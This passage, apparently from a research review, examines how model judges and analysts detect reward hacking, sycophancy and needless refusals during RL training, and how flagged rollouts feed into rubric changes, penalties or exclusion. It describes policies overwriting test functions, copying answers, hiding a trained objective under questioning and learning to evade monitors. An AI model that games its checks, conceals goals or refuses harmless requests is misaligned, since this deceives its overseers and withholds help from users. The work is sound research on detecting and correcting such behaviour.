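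Agreement with human reviewers was highest where the judgement was most explicit. It is easier to tell whether the policy gave up its position in a debate than whether it corrected a false premise in a question, because the correction may be so gentle that readers disagree about whether it happened. A developer therefore has more reason to trust an analyst's report that "the policy reversed its answer" than one that "the policy went along with a doubtful assumption".

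Human labels are also an imperfect standard. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three people independently labelled 48 conversations using written guidelines. They agreed on the final verdict in 86.1% of comparisons, with an alpha of 0.67, but their alpha was only 0.46 on whether the user had given a cue that might invite agreement. If people can't agree on whether there was such a cue, an analyst's answer can't be clearly right or wrong.

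The direction of a judge's mistakes matters as well as their number. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) had four people label 48 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with each other moderately well on the complete replies (a kappa of 0.63) and hardly at all on the ten that a length limit had cut off (0.14). When the judge disagreed with the majority, it almost always marked a correct reply, by the majority's label, as incorrect. One-sided mistakes like these don't cancel out in an average the way random ones partly do, so such a judge could distort a count of how often a policy abandons correct answers under pressure.

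There is less evidence on how reliably models diagnose over-refusal. Jordan compared model judges with human labels only on whether the policy had refused, but an analyst also has to decide whether the refusal was needless.

### Reading trajectories singly and in groups

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a benchmark for reward hacking in programming tasks. It consists of trajectories, which are conversations between a user and a coding agent, averaging 26 messages each. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories, and three software engineers checked them and rejected about a fifth. Of the 517 that remained, 268 contain a hack and 249 don't. In one hack, the agent copies the correct answers into its own predictions to get the highest score on a test. In another, it changes a time limit instead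 of making the program faster.

Six models read the trajectories one at a time or in groups of five or ten, without seeing the list of hack types. GPT-5.2 did best, with a detection score of 45% on single trajectories and 63% on groups. These were leading models in January 2026, and newer ones may do better.

The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for hacked trajectories and one for clean ones. It is therefore not the share of hacks caught, and a model gets some credit for not flagging clean trajectories. On the whole benchmark, a detector with no false alarms would score 45% if it caught about one hack in eight, and 63% if it caught about 35%. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved somewhat like this when it read trajectories one at a time, raising no false alarms but missing most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 points when it read them in groups of ten, the largest gain of any model.

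Groups of trajectories probably help because a model can compare an odd step with what other agents did. Models were also better at identifying the type of hack when most of the other trajectories in the group were clean. This is another reason to include outputs from earlier in training when comparing late rollouts.

TRACE also tests whether a model can correctly name the type of hack it has noticed. Models scored between 0.6 and 0.95 for hacks that show up in the structure of the code, such as altered tests, but between 0 and 0.4 for hacks that depend on intent or context, such as using leaked information. The overall figures are less clear, because the paper gives GPT-5.2 a score of 61% for naming hacks in single trajectories but elsewhere puts all the models between 35% and 41%. On either set of figures, models can notice that something is wrong and still give the wrong explanation, as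 RHDA's misnamed causes also showed.

The models were fairly consistent across three runs on the same outputs, agreeing with themselves 90.1% of the time on average (a kappa of 0.795). Agreement was perfect for some types of hack, but fell to 70.0% for manipulating the style of the code and 57.1% for manipulating how the program runs. A developer who gets one report of a subtle hack should therefore have the model read the output again before acting on it.

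Deshpande and colleagues report that people did well on structural and contextual hacks. However, the benchmark favours people, because human labels define the correct answers and the engineers had already removed trajectories they found unconvincing. The engineers sometimes disagreed about whether a hack was present (kappa of 0.776).

The researchers also read 34 trajectories for each model to see why it succeeded or failed. Models that caught a hack usually pointed to specific code and worked out its consequences, such as a test that would always pass because it compared a value with itself. Models that missed one often excused it because the user had accepted the result or because the agent had openly described the hack. Others treated the hack as merely poor engineering. Instructions to an analyst could address the first two mistakes by stating that neither approval nor openness makes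 a shortcut legitimate. The third is harder to fix, since it persisted when the test was rerun with more pointed instructions.

Some hacks leave almost no trace in the text, and a human reviewer who had only the text would find them hard to catch, as a language model does. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) studies policies that exploit a loophole without mentioning it in their written reasoning. It measures how much reasoning effort a policy uses on a problem, because a policy that already has the answer from a loophole needs less.

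### Finding a fault that nobody has described

The best-known test of whether people can discover a model's hidden objective is an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025. Researchers trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the training data found the objective, and the team without access did not. Only one team lacked the data, so its failure could have been due to skill or luck, but the result suggests that reviewers should see more than the outputs.

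In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model using the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 reward-model biases, then trained it to exploit those biases, and finally trained it to resist questions about its objective. After the last stage, an automated questioner almost never got the model to admit its objective, even when the questioner had been told what it was.

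The model's habits were still visible. It put population figures in brackets after country names, used needless decimal places, recommended films and urged users to vote. A careful reader could list these habits without realising that one objective connected them. An analyst that reads rollouts can report such habits even if the model doesn't admit to them, but it may need the training documents or tests of the reward model to explain them.

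*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic's researchers also gave this task to an automated investigator, with tools for questioning the model from the original game and analysing data. According to Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*, a software vendor's summary of the work, the investigator identified the root cause in 10% to 13% of attempts with realistic tools, and combining the findings of several investigations raised the figure to 42%.

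These figures are second-hand, and they aren't directly comparable with the human result, in which three of four teams succeeded, because researchers can cheaply run an automated investigation many times. They do suggest that a single automated investigation is poor evidence that a model has no hidden fault. They also cover only one model. Anthropic has released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, so that researchers can compare auditing agents and their tools more widely.

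### When most flags are false

Even an accurate analyst will raise mostly false alarms if hacking is rare. If 2% of 10,000 rollouts are hacked, and the analyst catches 80% of the hacks but also flags 5% of the clean rollouts, it will flag 160 hacked rollouts and 490 clean ones.

| | Hacked | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

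Only 160 of the 650 flags are correct, so the analyst's precision is about 25%. The assumed rates are realistic because the detector in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* caught 79% of the outputs that gamed the judge and, based on the reported figures, flagged about 6% of the others.

A judge's precision on a benchmark can be much higher than its precision during training if the behavior is rarer in training. *PersistBench* reports 83% precision and 81% recall for its sycophancy judge. Together with the judge's 78% accuracy on 50 examples, these figures imply that 31 examples were sycophantic and 19 were acceptable, and that the judge wrongly flagged 5 of the 19, or 26%. If only 2% of rollouts were sycophantic, a judge with the same error rates would have a precision of about 6%. The 26% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 19 examples,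 which may have been harder than ordinary rollouts, but the drop in precision is still too large to ignore.

Precision improves as a shortcut spreads. If 20% of the rollouts were hacked, the analyst in the table would raise 1,600 correct flags and 400 false ones, for a precision of 80%. Its flags are least reliable when the shortcut first appears, which is also when stopping the run would prevent the most damage.

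Having the same model read every flagged rollout a second time will remove some accidental flags but keep most of those that come from a consistent misunderstanding. If the errors in the two readings were independent, 128 hacked rollouts and about 25 clean ones would receive two flags, and precision would rise to 84%. But errors are unlikely to be independent when the same model reads the same text, and the models in TRACE repeated their own verdicts about 90% of the time.

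### Correcting the count with a human sample

In the example, the analyst flags 6.5% of the rollouts, more than three times the true rate of hacking. A developer who knows the analyst's error rates can correct this:

estimated rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, the correct 2%. But when hacking is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change the estimate substantially. If the true rate were 6% and the developer still assumed 5%, the analyst would flag 748 rollouts and the estimate would be 3.3%. Error rates taken from a benchmark or an earlier stage of training may easily be wrong by one percentage point.

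A safer method is to have people read a random sample of the current rollouts, including some that the analyst did not flag. Suppose they read 130 of the 650 flagged rollouts and find 32 hacks, then read 500 of the 9,350 unflagged ones and find 2. The estimated number of hacks is

650 × 32/130 + 9,350 × 2/500 ≈ 160 + 37 = 197

which is close to the true 200. The estimate of what the analyst missed is still rough. With two hacks in 500 readings, the 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 5 to 134. Reading 630 rollouts at random, without using the flags, would also give an unbiased estimate of the total, but its margin of error would be about one and a half times as large.

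Human review of a sample of unflagged outputs can find problems that model judges missed, even though nearly all of the sample is clean. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a study of AI tutors, researchers reviewed all 530 cases on which two model judges disagreed and a random 100 on which they agreed. They found sycophancy in 520 of the disagreements and in 10 of the agreed cases, and both judges had passed all 10.

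Disagreement between judges was an excellent way to find sycophancy, but agreement didn't rule it out. Human labels replaced the judges' labels only in the cases people read, so any similar mistakes in the unread cases where the judges agreed would remain in the results and make the reported rate of sycophancy too low. To correct the rate, the researchers would have had to apply the sample's error rate to those cases. They caution that their rates should be read together with the audit figures.

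### Blind spots that models share

An analyst is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the scorer. This is a risk in AMARIS, which by default uses GPT-OSS-120B for both jobs. If the model mistakes confident self-praise for evidence of quality, it may give the answer a high score and then report that the score was deserved. The analyst's separate instructions to look for flaws in the rubric could help, but they don't change the model's knowledge or preferences. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the models used for scoring and diagnosis may both be biased.

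Using another company's model may help less than it seems. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with each other 90.9% of the time in TRACE, about as often as a single model agreed with itself. If two models were each right two thirds of the time and made unrelated mistakes, they would agree on only about 56% of cases. The low detection scores and high agreement suggest that the three models largely missed the same hacks. The ratings from Abahana's two judges also usually rose and fell together on single prompts, which would be reassuring only if their errors were independent.

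Human reviewers have different weaknesses. They get tired, and the human results above come from careful readings of at most a few hundred outputs, so they probably overstate how accurate a reviewer would be on the thousandth output of the week. Fluent or flattering writing can also mislead reviewers, as it seems to have misled the users who liked the sycophantic GPT-4o. Human review of a sample corrects an analyst's errors only where the reviewers don't make the same ones.

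An analyst's report could mislead a reviewer, because a confident explanation that quotes the output accurately may persuade someone who would have reached a different verdict from the output alone. Reviewers should therefore label the output before they see the report, as the readers in the CHERRL audit did, without seeing the detectors' answers.

### Dividing the work

The evidence supports using the analyst to search broadly and people to check a sample. At one minute each, a person would need about 167 hours to read all 10,000 rollouts in the example, and ten and a half hours to read the sample of 630. The analyst can compare rollouts in groups that include earlier outputs, quote what looks suspicious and suggest a cause. A program can then confirm that the quotations appear in the outputs and count any fixed phrases across the whole run.

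People should first decide what a good answer to the prompts looks like, because the studies of sycophancy show how much readers can differ about this. They can then label random samples of flagged and unflagged outputs, with at least two people labeling some of the same outputs to measure their agreement. Outputs on which two models disagree deserve extra attention, but they should be counted separately from the random samples because they are much more likely to contain faults.

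Developers should trust an analyst less about causes than about symptoms. They can settle whether the policy often praises users by counting the cases and reading a few of them. To establish that the reward model caused the praise, they need a paired edit and a comparison with the policy from before training. A specialist should also read the output when the diagnosis depends on expert knowledge, such as whether a refusal to discuss a medicine was justified.

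Using different models for the analyst and the scorer is a sensible precaution, even if it removes only some of their shared errors. Humans need to review new samples as training continues, because the policy changes and an analyst that detected 80% of last week's shortcuts may detect far fewer of the new ones.

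## Using diagnoses to change the reward

A diagnosis affects the policy only if the developer uses it to change training. Suppose the analyst model reports needless refusals, and the developer checks the report against a sample of outputs reviewed by people and finds it credible. The developer can then rewrite the rubric to give refusals less reward, subtract a penalty from the reward of each rollout the analyst flags, or leave the flagged rollouts out of the update.

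### What each change does to the update

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the cetirizine question: a refusal, two useful answers that suggest asking a pharmacist if in doubt, and a useful answer without that suggestion. Under the original rubric, read literally, they score 6, 5, 5 and 3. The table shows the advantages GRPO would calculate from these scores and after each change.

| Change | Refusal | Each useful answer with a referral | Useful answer without a referral |
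|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.15 | +0.23 | −1.61 |
| Penalty of 3 points on the refusal | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Refusal left out | None | +0.71 | −1.41 |
| Safety criterion rewritten | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

In the last row, the developer has limited the safety criterion to changes that go against the label or need a doctor's judgement. All four answers now earn its 3 points, so they score 6, 8, 8 and 6.

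The update makes the refusal more probable if the reward is unchanged and less probable if the penalty is applied. Excluding the refusal removes it from the update, so refusals become rarer only indirectly, as the good answers become more probable.

The penalty and the new rubric produce the same advantages here, but they differ when the analyst makes a mistake. If the analyst overlooks the refusal, the refusal is not penalized and gets +1.15 again, whereas the new rubric applies even to answers that aren't flagged. If the analyst flags one of the good answers instead of the refusal, a penalty gives that good answer −1.26 and the refusal +1.26. Excluding the flagged answer does less harm, because the model loses a good example but isn't trained against it. A badly rewritten rubric can do the most damage, because it changes the scores of every answer to every prompt that uses it.

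None of the three helps when all four answers are the same refusal, because GRPO then has no better answer to reinforce.

### How AMARIS rewrites a rubric

AMARIS uses its diagnoses to rewrite the rubric. GPT-5.1 rewrites it using the summary of the training step and the records retrieved from memory.

Wu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of rubric update. A defensive update is meant to stop a bad behaviour, an advancing update raises the standard once the policy meets the current one, and a maintaining update is meant to keep the rubric stable. They sorted the 1,200 updates from their three runs by main purpose.

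| Steps | Defensive | Advancing | Maintaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–80 | 126 | 62 | 52 |
| 81–160 | 92 | 101 | 47 |
| 161–240 | 57 | 127 | 56 |
| 241–320 | 38 | 84 | 118 |
| 321–400 | 21 | 39 | 180 |

"Maintaining" is a generous label. These updates still made about 2.5 edits each, compared with 2.9 for defensive updates and 3.3 for advancing ones.

Most edits adjusted existing criteria. Of 3,480 edits, 32% changed a weight, 29% reworded a criterion and 16% added one. The rest split, deleted or merged criteria. Four fifths of the splits were in defensive updates, where a broad criterion often had to be replaced with several precise ones. Four fifths of the deletions were in maintaining updates.

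The amoxicillin case shows a defensive update in detail. The memory contained a warning that a general penalty on refusals had backfired, so GPT-5.1 made five narrower edits:

- It reworded the criterion on dose changes to allow standard advice, such as not doubling a missed dose.
- It reduced the points for recommending a professional from 0.75 to 0.40.
- It reduced the points for cautious language from 0.50 to 0.25.
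- It added 0.90 points for standard guidance that includes warning signs.
- It added a penalty of 0.75 for refusing a harmless medical question without offering next steps or a specific reason.

Under the old rubric, the refusal could score 3.25, and a good answer scored 3 or 4 depending on how the scorer read the criterion on doses. Under the new one, the refusal can score at most 1.90 and a good answer can score 4.30.

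In the DNA gyrase case, GPT-5.1 corrected the ranking of two answers mainly by adding a criterion. A vague, hedged answer had scored 2.65, while a short answer that explained the mechanism without hedging would have scored 2.25. GPT-5.1 cut the points for listing facts and for acknowledging uncertainty, but these cuts alone would have left the vague answer ahead, 1.95 to 1.85. It also added 0.75 for an explanation that supports the chosen option, which raises the short answer to 2.60.

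In one chemistry case, an edit to the rubric fixed one fault and created another. The prompt asked for a balanced equation, and the policy gave the right one but repeated it under three headings. The old rubric gave separate points for having a final-answer block (1.2), for its completeness (1.5) and for its heading (0.8). GPT-5.1 merged these into one criterion that requires exactly one such block and is worth 3.5 points, while correct chemistry is still worth only 1.

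Read literally, the new rubric gives 3.5 points to a wrong equation in one tidy block and 1 point to a correct equation repeated under several headings. The old rubric would have given the wrong equation 5.5 points and the correct one 6.5, which at least ranked the correct answer higher. A sensible scorer might withhold the 3.5 points from a wrong equation, but the criterion doesn't require it. The evidence for this update even included an answer with polished structure and wrong chemistry.

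The balance of the rubrics also shifted during training. In a sample that Wu and colleagues sorted by hand, the average number of correctness criteria fell from about six to four, and the number of safety criteria fell from four to just over two. Bonus criteria, for extras such as examples or alternative perspectives, rose from one to more than six. An answer can earn bonus points by adding material, and Mahmoud and colleagues linked this incentive to medical answers almost tripling in length. In AMARIS, conciseness was the main aim of 92 of the 413 advancing updates, which may have limited this effect.

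### What the benchmark results show

With one rubric shared by all prompts, training with AMARIS raised the GPQA-Diamond score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 35.0 to 41.1, or to 39.2 without memory. Wu and colleagues also compared several ways of supplying the reward, and the figures for the same settings differ slightly between their comparisons.

| Source of reward | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench | IFBench | WritingBench |
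|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 35.0 | 22.7 | 28.2 | 45.2 |
| One overall score, with a reference answer | 39.2 | 33.5 | 34.3 | 56.4 |
| First rubric, never revised | 38.9 | 33.7 | 35.2 | 57.1 |
| Revised without memory | 39.1 | 33.9 | 35.3 | 57.4 |
| Final AMARIS rubric, frozen from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 59.9 |
| Revised with memory (full AMARIS) | 41.2 | 35.5 | 36.3 | 60.3 |

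The frozen final rubric accounts for most of the benefit. On GPQA-Diamond, it gained 2.0 of the 2.3 points by which the full system beat a rubric that never changed, and it did equally well on HealthBench. Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to AMARIS matching its criteria to the stage of training. A simpler reading is that the policy mainly needed a better rubric. AMARIS still needed the diagnoses from a full run to write that rubric, but the result suggests that a developer could diagnose one run, keep the final rubric and train later policies on it with much less compute.

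The row without memory matters more for judging the diagnoses themselves. In that setting, the analyst still reads the rollouts and GPT-5.1 still revises the rubric, but using only evidence from the current step. This improved the four scores in the table by 0.1 to 0.3 over never revising. The gain may be small because AMARIS writes the first shared rubric from an analysis of the first batch, so even the unrevised rubric benefits from some diagnosis. But revising without memory also added no more than 0.3 points on any benchmark when each prompt had its own rubric from the dataset. Diagnosing the current outputs therefore seems to help little unless the system can compare them with earlier ones.

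These differences are hard to separate from chance. The score of 41.1 has a standard deviation of 0.95, more than three times the gap between the frozen and live rubrics. The gap between running with and without memory is about twice the standard deviation. But the standard deviation comes from testing one trained policy five times, so it leaves out the variation between training runs. These data don't show whether a second run with the same settings would have scored a point or two higher or lower.

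In another comparison in the appendix, GPT-4o replaced GPT-5.1 for writing summaries and revising rubrics. The WritingBench score fell from 60.4 to 58.2 with a shared rubric but rose from 59.8 to 61.1 with a rubric for each prompt. GPT-4o may work better in one setting than the other, but the pattern could also be due to chance.

The overall score in the table's second row came from GPT-OSS-120B, which judged each answer against the training goal and a reference answer without any rubric. Training with this score matched AMARIS without memory on GPQA-Diamond and was at most about a point behind it on the other benchmarks in the table. The full AMARIS system beat the overall score by 2 points on GPQA-Diamond and 3.9 on WritingBench. In a repeat with Qwen3-4B as the policy, AMARIS again beat the overall score, by 2.5 to 2.9 points on GPQA-Diamond. The evidence that AMARIS outperforms a plain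 judge is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation of why it does.

To isolate the effect of the diagnosis, Wu and colleagues would need to test a version of AMARIS that keeps the memory and the revisions but stores scores or raw outputs instead of the analyst's reports. Their test of different analysts doesn't isolate this effect because it also changed the scorer.

The AMARIS paper offers more direct evidence on the rubrics. GPT-5.4 compared rubrics without knowing their origin and preferred the final AMARIS rubric in 68% of cases, the final rubric from training without memory in 24%, and the first rubric in 8%. It also rated the AMARIS rubrics harder to exploit, giving them 8.1 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for rubrics from training without memory. With memory, GPT-5.1 undid 75 edits within eight steps, down from 118 without it. But a policy in training can still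 exploit a rubric that a model judges to be robust, and none of the seven benchmarks measures over-refusal or sycophancy directly. The results show better policies overall but don't establish that AMARIS fixed the behaviours it diagnosed.

### Penalising and excluding flagged rollouts

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested penalties and exclusion in settings where the researchers could identify every hack. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on three tasks, repeating each experiment ten times. In the main task, the policy solved programming problems and could earn the reward by overwriting the function that tests its code. In the second, it answered medical questions that ended with the patient's own diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. It received 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and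 0.5 for agreeing with a mistaken patient, so sycophancy scored higher than an honest mistake. In the third, it wrote biographies and could raise its score by inventing details.

They used two kinds of monitor, a language-model judge and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's activations. On the programming task, most runs still hacked despite penalties from either monitor. The policies trained with the judge ended up only slightly better at programming than before training, and those trained with the probe ended up slightly worse.

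For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. Random mistakes don't favour any particular kind of answer, so the policy can't learn to benefit from them as it can from a real monitor's mistakes, which follow patterns. Gao and colleagues similarly concluded that simple random error in reward models could not explain why the true reward fell.

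The rewards in the programming task make it possible to estimate how accurate a random-error monitor needs to be. Code that compiles earns 0.5 points, passing the tests earns 3 more, and a flag costs 3. If the monitor has accuracy *a* and an honest attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the average rewards are

hack: 3.5 − 3a

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

An honest attempt earns more reward on average than a hack when the monitor's accuracy *a* is above 1 − *s*/2, where *s* is the success rate of honest attempts. That rate was about 35% when hacking began to spread, so the monitor would need an accuracy above 82.5%. At 90% accuracy, a hack earns 0.80 on average and an honest attempt earns 1.25. At 70%, a hack earns 1.40 and an honest attempt earns 0.65. This is only a rough guide, because GRPO compares answers with others to the same prompt, and some prompts are much harder than others.

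Making the problems easier would also help, according to the formula. If honest attempts succeeded 60% of the time, a monitor with 70% accuracy would be enough to break even. Wong and colleagues found that easier problems helped even without a monitor. Hacking took over in all runs on the hard set, where the policy initially solved 20% of the problems, but in only 60% of runs on the easy set, where it initially solved 49%.

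A stronger penalty suppresses hacking better but can also damage the policy. On the programming task, light or infrequent penalties had almost no effect. When the penalty grew with the monitor's score and had twice the weight of a correct solution, the policy's correct answers collapsed in 40% of runs.

Whether exclusion worked better than a penalty depended on the monitor. With probes, exclusion did more to keep the monitor reliable, although the model still hacked in some runs. With language-model judges, exclusion had no benefit. A smaller set of experiments from 2025 on the same programming loophole, with three runs per setting, had favoured penalties for both kinds of monitor, though exclusion did less harm to programming ability at the same monitor accuracy. Developers can't yet assume that either method is generally better.

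The results for sycophancy on the medical task are more encouraging. The first probe had no effect, and the first judge helped only a little. Wong and colleagues then set the monitors to flag more answers, made the questions easier and used a stronger judge. With these changes, penalties from the judge reduced sycophancy by 23.2 percentage points compared with no monitor, without lowering performance. The improved probe, now used to exclude flagged answers instead of penalizing them, reduced sycophancy by 22.4 points but lowered performance by 1.2. Both methods reduced sycophancy to about the level of a policy trained on a reward without the loophole.

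The same approach was less reliable for invented biographical details, which fell by 86.2 points with the improved judge but by only 9 with the probe. In all three tasks, Wong and colleagues designed the monitors knowing which behaviour they wanted to suppress. An analyst looking for an unknown shortcut would not have that knowledge.

### When the analyst becomes a proxy

Once flags affect the reward, the policy trains on

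new reward = score − penalty × flag

Here the flag is 1 if the analyst objects and 0 if it doesn't. Training raises this total, but its second part measures the analyst's judgment, not quality. If the analyst mistakes deserved praise for flattery, the policy learns to withhold deserved praise. Policies can also learn to evade a monitor that affects their reward. The analyst then becomes another proxy, and the bias term includes its systematic mistakes as well as the scorer's.

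A verdict affects the reward less directly when it is used to rewrite the rubric. In AMARIS, a report on one rollout has to be summarized and then used to revise the rubric before it can affect any score, and the revised rubric applies to all answers. A single mistaken report probably has little influence, but a mistake that the analyst repeats at every step can still shape the rubric over hundreds of revisions.

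Using an analyst's verdicts in training also makes it harder to tell whether a repair has worked. If the analyst then flags fewer rollouts, the policy may have improved, or its remaining faults may be ones the analyst doesn't notice. Defensive updates in AMARIS fell from 126 in the first 80 steps to 21 in the last 80, which fits either explanation. To distinguish the two, a developer needs a measurement that training has not used.

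*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a related result about automatic verifiers. A verifier could accept the same answers in two cases, one where they are all correct and one where some are wrong. If the verifier is the only source of information about correctness, training produces the same record in both cases, so no program that examines only this record can tell them apart, however much of it the developer saves. An alarm that catches the wrong answers in the second case must therefore raise false alarms equally often in the first.

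An analyst can overcome this limit if it has other information about correctness, such as medical knowledge or a reference answer. The proof therefore supports adding a second, independent check, but it doesn't show that the check must be kept out of training.

Moya and colleagues use their own checks to change the training update. In their experiment, a small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, and a faulty verifier checked only the last two. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then used true labels to adjust the update to discourage wrong answers that the verifier accepted, without slowing the overall growth in acceptance. Checking a quarter of the accepted answers was enough to raise correctness to 95.2%. However, these labels were always right, unlike an analyst's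 verdicts.

Keeping a second analyst out of training lets developers measure whether the first one helped. The second analyst should read a regular sample of rollouts, and its verdicts should not affect the scores, the rubric or the choice of rollouts. Training then has no direct way to favour answers that exploit the second analyst's mistakes. Gao and colleagues used their gold model this way. If developers use the second analyst's verdicts to choose among many saved policies, they also select for its mistakes, though much less strongly than thousands of training updates would.

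Keeping an analyst out of training doesn't guarantee that it stays accurate. Wong and colleagues had three other models judge the outputs of policies trained against a Qwen3 judge. The Qwen3 judge's accuracy dropped by 43%, and that of the other three by 30% to 34%, although no policy had trained against them. The confidence intervals are wide because the comparison used only three runs, but the judges clearly shared weaknesses.

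Testing the candidates before training may not show which one will stay reliable during training. The judges in these experiments were about equally accurate at the start, but programming performance ended at 19.4% with the stronger model, GLM 5.1, as the judge and 12.7% with Qwen3. A second analyst therefore doesn't replace the human sample.

### Suppressing one bias can strengthen another

Even an accurate diagnosis can lead to a repair that causes a different problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested a common remedy for long answers. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a Skywork reward model, and subtracted a penalty for length:

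new reward = reward-model score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs for each value. The table compares training without the penalty (λ = 0) to training with the largest penalty (λ = 8).

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Largest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the policy expressed in its answers (0–1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
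| How well that confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

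Lamparth and colleagues explain this as optimisation moving from length to confidence. Hedges such as "I'm not certain, but" add length, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers. This explains the rise in confidence better than it explains the drop in accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, so the penalty may also have removed text that helped the policy answer correctly.

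They call the general problem *reward bias substitution* and classify the results of a repair by whether true quality improved and whether another unwanted feature changed.

| True quality | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

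A test on a fixed set of answers can't reliably distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this holds even when the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set. They construct cases with the same reward, repair and test answers, but different starting policies. The test results are identical, but the outcomes of training differ because the trained policies write answers that aren't in the test.

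This also limits what paired edits can show. Suppose a developer changes the reward and finds that adding praise no longer raises the score of five old answers. The policy may still start writing answers with some other feature that the old ones lacked. To find out, the developer has to train a policy briefly on the new reward, or use that reward to choose the best of many sampled answers, and then examine the results.

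Published repairs can fail in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a method that adjusts rewards to remove their correlation with length. Across answers to different prompts, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models all favoured shorter answers after the adjustment, and three had a larger length bias than before. Only comparisons within a prompt matter to GRPO. In one case, choosing answers with the adjusted reward also lowered accuracy on a set of maths problems by 3.6 percentage points.

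They recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy before and after a repair, whichever of them it targets. A length penalty, for example, could also favour sycophancy. In 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, those that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and prompt. The penalty didn't measurably increase sycophancy in their training runs, but none of the 30 published repairs they reviewed had reported enough about other biases to rule out replacing one bias with another.
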